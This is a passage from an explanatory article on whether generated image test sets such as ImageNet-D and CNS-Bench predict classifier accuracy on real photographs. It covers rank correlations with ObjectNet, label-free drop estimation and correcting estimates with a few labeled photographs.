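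There was also little to predict on ImageNetV2, because hardly any model scored much higher there than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest. One of the best, trained with 300 million extra images, only cut the drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. But on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, a model trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment scored 11.2 points higher than expected. So training on artificial changes can help with real images, at least when the real change is large and somewhat similar to the artificial ones.

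These experiments used blur, noise and attacks, not generated scenes, so they don't show whether accuracy on generated snow predicts accuracy on real snow. They do imply that if ordinary ImageNet accuracy already ranks models well on new photographs, any generated set must rank them better to help choose between them.

Dünkel and colleagues found that accuracy on the line also holds within CNS-Bench, where models that are more accurate on unchanged images tend to be more accurate on changed ones. After they removed this effect in the DeiT3 family, model size had a correlation of −0.36 with accuracy on changed images, so the larger models were, if anything, slightly less robust than their accuracy on unchanged images would suggest.

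### Estimating a drop without labels

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tried to predict the size of a drop. Their method needs new photographs but no labels for them:

1. Measure how much a model's behaviour changes between ordinary images and images with an artificial corruption.
2. Repeat this for many corruptions, and fit a line that predicts the accuracy drop from the change in behaviour.
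3. Measure the change in behaviour on the new photographs, and read the predicted drop off the line.

The best measure of behaviour was the difference of confidences, which is a classifier's average confidence on ordinary images minus its average confidence on the new ones. Its confidence on an image is the highest probability it gives to any class. Suppose the average falls from 80% to 62%, a difference of 18 points. If accuracy drops on corrupted images were typically 1.3 times the difference, the predicted accuracy drop is about 23 points.

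The table gives the average error of the predictions, in percentage points, over 12 networks.

| Prediction | Error on held-out corruptions | Error on new real images |
|---|---|---|
| No drop at all | 33 | 23 |
| Accuracy equals average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Line fitted to the difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The Fréchet distance between the two image collections, the same kind of measure as FID, did as well as the difference of confidences on held-out corruptions. On the real images, it did worse than using the average confidence. A method can therefore do well on artificial changes and poorly on real ones.

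Fitting the line on corruptions did help, lowering the error to 5.0 points from the 7.2 points given by using the difference of confidences directly as the predicted drop. The corruptions supplied the relation between confidence and accuracy, while the size of the change came from the new photographs. An average error of 5 points is still about as large as most of the accuracy drops on LANCE.

Two exceptions matter for generated test sets. The method didn't improve the predictions for a network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, and Guillory and colleagues suggest that fitting the line on artificial corruptions doesn't suit a network trained to resist them. The same problem might arise if a classifier were trained on generated images and the line were fitted on a generated test set. The method also failed on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.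 Its average error there was 38.9 points, and fitting the line on natural shifts instead of corruptions only lowered it to 29.3.

Repeating the experiment with CNS-Bench's snow and fog in place of blur and noise would show whether generated changes give a better line.

### Generated weather and real weather

CNS-Bench has been compared directly with photographs. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the training images from OOD-CV, a collection of real images of ten kinds of object, sorted by five kinds of change, including weather. They then tested it on OOD-CV's weather photographs and on generated pictures of the same ten kinds of object, with weather strength set at scales up to 3.

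The classifier's accuracy on the generated pictures stayed at about 95% up to a scale of 1.5. It fell at scales of 2 and above, most of all in fog, but never as low as on the real photographs, so the generated weather understated the loss.

Dünkel and colleagues attribute the difference to OOD-CV, whose weather photographs also differ from its ordinary ones in image quality, image size and noise. If they are right, some of the drop on real photographs is not caused by weather, and the generated images better isolate the effect of snow or fog.

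Alternatively, the generated weather may be too mild. At scale 1.5, where accuracy was still flat, people clearly identified the change in only about half of the CNS-Bench pictures they checked. The adapter also preserves the layout, so a large, central object stays large and central in a generated blizzard. In a real blizzard, the photographer may be further away and snow may cover half the object. If Dünkel and colleagues applied their usual filter to these pictures, it would also have removed many of the hardest ones.

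Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Researchers could separate their effects by asking people to rate how heavy the weather looks in real and generated pictures, then comparing accuracy on pictures with the same rating. The real photographs would also need ordinary counterparts of similar size and quality.

Even if Dünkel and colleagues are entirely right, the generated test may poorly predict how much scores drop in real use. Noise and poor image quality often come with bad weather, because there is less light and the lens gets wet. Researchers who want to measure the effect of fog alone should remove these other effects. But a carmaker needs to know the whole loss on foggy days, and a test that isolates the fog will tend to underestimate it.

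Dünkel and colleagues offer two other signs that their pictures are realistic. They found generated pictures that look much like two OOD-CV photographs, though this doesn't show that such pictures are typical of the benchmark. They also trained a ResNet-50 further on a mixture of generated pictures and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R but fell from 80.2% to 78.1% on ordinary ImageNet. The gain on ImageNet-R shows that the generated styles have something in common with real paintings and sculptures, but it doesn't show that a 10-point drop on generated paintings means a 10-point drop on real ones.

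### ImageNet-D and ObjectNet: the size of the drop

Zhang and colleagues tested the same models on ImageNet-D and on ObjectNet's real photographs. The table shows how many points six of these models lose on each set, compared with ImageNet.

| Model | Drop on ObjectNet | Drop on ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 35.3 | 55.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 37.4 | 60.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 19.6 | 40.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 13.1 | 46.1 |
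| MiniGPT-4 | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| LLaVA | 3.3 | 29.7 |

Every model's drop is larger on ImageNet-D than on ObjectNet, as expected, since ImageNet-D keeps only pictures that fooled other models. But no fixed correction would convert one drop into the other. ResNet-101's drop on ImageNet-D is about 1.6 times its drop on ObjectNet, while the ratio for LLaVA is nine. Of the two CLIP models, the one that loses more on ImageNet-D loses less on ObjectNet, and the same is true of MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA.

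### ImageNet-D and ObjectNet: the ranking

The ranking looks much better at first. Zhang and colleagues' main table covers 14 models, which can be ranked by their accuracy on each set. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the two rankings agree, so the correlations in this section are calculated here from their published accuracies. The formula for the rank correlation is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

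where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the 14 models, the squared differences add up to 40, so

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\times 40}{14\times 195} \approx 0.91$$

The two rankings would agree fairly well even if ImageNet-D gave no information about which model is better within each type, so their agreement doesn't show that ImageNet-D is almost as good as real photographs for choosing a model. Seven of the 14 models are classifiers trained on ImageNet, three are CLIP models and four are large vision-language models. On both sets, every vision-language model beats every CLIP model, and every CLIP model beats every ImageNet-trained classifier. If the order within each type were random, the correlation would still average 0.85. If ImageNet-D reversed the order within all three types, it would be 0.69.

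Here are the seven ImageNet-trained classifiers on their own:

| Model | Accuracy on ObjectNet | Rank | Accuracy on ImageNet-D | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 34.8% | 1 | 12.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 34.4% | 2 | 11.0% | 4 | 4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 32.7% | 3 | 9.3% | 6 | 9 |
| ResNet-101 | 32.3% | 4 | 12.6% | 1 | 9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 31.9% | 5 | 11.9% | 3 | 4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 27.6% | 6 | 8.1% | 7 | 1 |
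| VGG19 | 27.2% | 7 | 10.3% | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 32, and the correlation is

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\times 32}{7\times 48} \approx 0.43$$

Ranking the seven models at random would produce at least this much agreement nearly one time in five, so the table is weak evidence that the scores agree at all. In the supplement, the correlation over all 17 ImageNet-trained classifiers is 0.70, which is real agreement but well below 0.91.

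The next table compares this with the simplest alternative, ranking models by their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Models | ImageNet-D against ObjectNet | ImageNet against ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| The 10 without vision-language models | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 7 ImageNet-trained classifiers | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 17 ImageNet-trained classifiers | 0.70 | 0.99 |

Classifiers trained on ImageNet rank in almost exactly the same order by ordinary ImageNet accuracy as by accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs. This is an example of "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models' accuracy on a standard test set closely tracks their accuracy on data from a different distribution. Using scores on ImageNet-D, a generated set, makes predictions of the ObjectNet ranking worse.

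ImageNet-D is more useful for comparing models with different kinds of training. CLIP models do far better than the classifiers on ObjectNet despite similar ImageNet accuracy, and ImageNet-D also shows this advantage. Taori and colleagues had already found that training on larger and more diverse data was the main way to do better on shifted test sets than ImageNet accuracy predicts. However, testing three CLIP models against seven classifiers gives only one comparison between two kinds of training, and ImageNet-D's generator may favour CLIP.

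The vision-language models' ranking is less informative, because random guessing on their two-option test would score higher than all ten other models did on ImageNet-D and nine of the ten did on ObjectNet.

Some of the disagreement within families is probably noise. The 17 classifiers all score between 7.4% and 14.4% on ImageNet-D. With 4,835 pictures, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so neighbouring models could easily swap ranks. The choice of pictures may matter too, since it penalizes models that share the surrogates' mistakes. ViT-L/16 ranks third of seven on ObjectNet but sixth on ImageNet-D, and two of the surrogates were also large vision transformers. The choice of pictures can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because another surrogate was a ResNet-50, and ResNet-101 ranks first on ImageNet-D.

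ObjectNet is also an imperfect check on ImageNet-D, because the two sets vary different attributes. Across the seven classifiers, scores on ObjectNet have a correlation of 0.25 with scores on ImageNet-D's background pictures, 0.36 with its material pictures and 0.72 with its texture pictures. The background correlation is the lowest, though I would expect it to be the highest because ObjectNet varies the room. I wouldn't read much into that order with so few models, but it gives no sign that ImageNet-D's background pictures measure the same weakness as ObjectNet's rooms.

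### Ninety networks and four generators

Newer generators make it possible to compare errors on real photographs with errors on closely matched generated pictures. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, an October 2026 paper, started from 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model described each photograph, and four recent generators drew new pictures from the descriptions. Three of them redrew the whole set, and the slowest redrew 1,000 pictures.

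The researchers then trained 90 networks of different designs on generated pictures alone and tested each one on generated pictures and photographs it hadn't seen. For each generator, networks with higher error on generated pictures also had higher error on photographs. The relation was close to linear, with an $r^2$ of up to 0.92 (for Qwen-Image).

This agreement is surprising because the real and generated images hardly overlap, at least as a network processes them. Another network separated them almost perfectly, although many of the generated images look like photographs to people. The paper concludes that the agreement must come from the networks themselves, which tend to learn rules that work on both kinds of image.

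The result is encouraging for rankings, but the setting differs from that of ImageNet-D or CNS-Bench. These networks were trained on generated pictures, whereas most robustness tests use classifiers trained on photographs. The experiment also didn't change backgrounds or add snow, so it compares ordinary errors rather than accuracy drops. The 90 networks range from simple convolutional networks to much more elaborate ones, and this wide range of quality raises the correlation, as the three model families did for ImageNet-D. The correlation among good networks alone would be more useful for choosing between two of them.

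The two errors can also differ even when they are linearly related. If the real error were always 5 points plus twice the generated error, $r^2$ would be 1, but the generated error would still be a bad estimate of the real one. Fitting the line requires real photographs. The paper calls the error on generated pictures an unreliable proxy and recommends photographs for validation and for choosing a model.

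### Correcting the estimate with a few photographs

A small set of labeled photographs can correct a large generated set. Suppose someone has 200 labeled photographs of animals in snow and makes a generated counterpart of each from a description. They also generate 10,000 more snowy pictures in the same way, covering the same range of scenes. The corrected estimate of accuracy on real snow is

$$\hat{a} = \bar{r}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_N - \bar{g}_n)$$

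where $\bar{r}_n$ is the accuracy on the 200 photographs, $\bar{g}_n$ the accuracy on their counterparts, $\bar{g}_N$ the accuracy on the large generated set, and $\lambda$ a weight. Statisticians call this a control variate. If the model scores 80% on the photographs, 90% on the counterparts and 92% on the large set, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the estimate is 81%. The generated pictures are much too easy, but that cancels out. They only show that the 200 scenes were probably slightly harder than average.

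How much this helps depends on $r$, the correlation between the model's results on a photograph and on its counterpart. With a very large generated set and the best choice of $\lambda$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}\,\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

For 200 photographs and an accuracy of 80%, the first factor is 2.8 points. The table shows what the generated pictures add.

| Correlation $r$ | Standard error | Equivalent number of photographs |
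|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 points | 200 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 points | 220 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 points | 556 |

So 10,000 generated pictures may be worth only about 20 extra photographs, unless the model tends to fail on the same scenes whether they are generated or photographed. This condition is different from and stricter than the one the 90 networks met, because two sets can rank networks in the same order even if each network fails on unrelated scenes in each set.

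*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses generated pictures to produce a list of possible labels for each new photograph, rather than to estimate accuracy. Each list contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The usual way to list a photograph's possible labels, with a 95% chance of including the correct one, uses labeled photographs to set a cutoff. Each possible label gets a score that is high when the model gives the label a low probability. The cutoff is chosen so that about 95% of the correct labels score below it, and a new photograph's list contains every label below the cutoff. With fewer than 19 labeled photographs, the list must contain every label to guarantee 95%, which makes it useless.

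Bashari and colleagues take the cutoff from a large generated set but keep it between two of the scores from the real photographs. If the generated cutoff falls outside that range, the nearer of the two scores replaces it. Which two scores are used depends on the sizes of the two sets and on settings the user chooses, so the user can set a floor, say 80%, below which the probability can't fall however unrealistic the generated pictures are. The floor assumes that the labeled photographs resemble the ones the model will meet later, so a floor based on photographs of light snow isn't guaranteed to hold in a blizzard. In tests on ImageNet with pictures from Stable Diffusion and Flux, the method made the lists more useful, and it helped with as few as 15 real examples.

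van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, work mainly with tables of data, where some groups of people have very few records. They train a generator on the real test records and use it to produce many more records for a small group. They also do this with several independently trained generators and use the spread of the results as a margin of error. In their experiments, this estimated a model's accuracy on small groups better than the few real records did.

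The method is harder to apply to pictures of rare scenes. A generator trained on real records of a small group has some information about that group, while a text-to-image model's training data may not include any image of a bench in a swimming pool. The margin of error covers only the differences between generators. If five generators all draw empty plates for prompts about plates of food, their results will agree closely, so the margin will be narrow even though the estimate for real photographs is wrong. A few dozen labeled photographs of plates would reveal the mistake.
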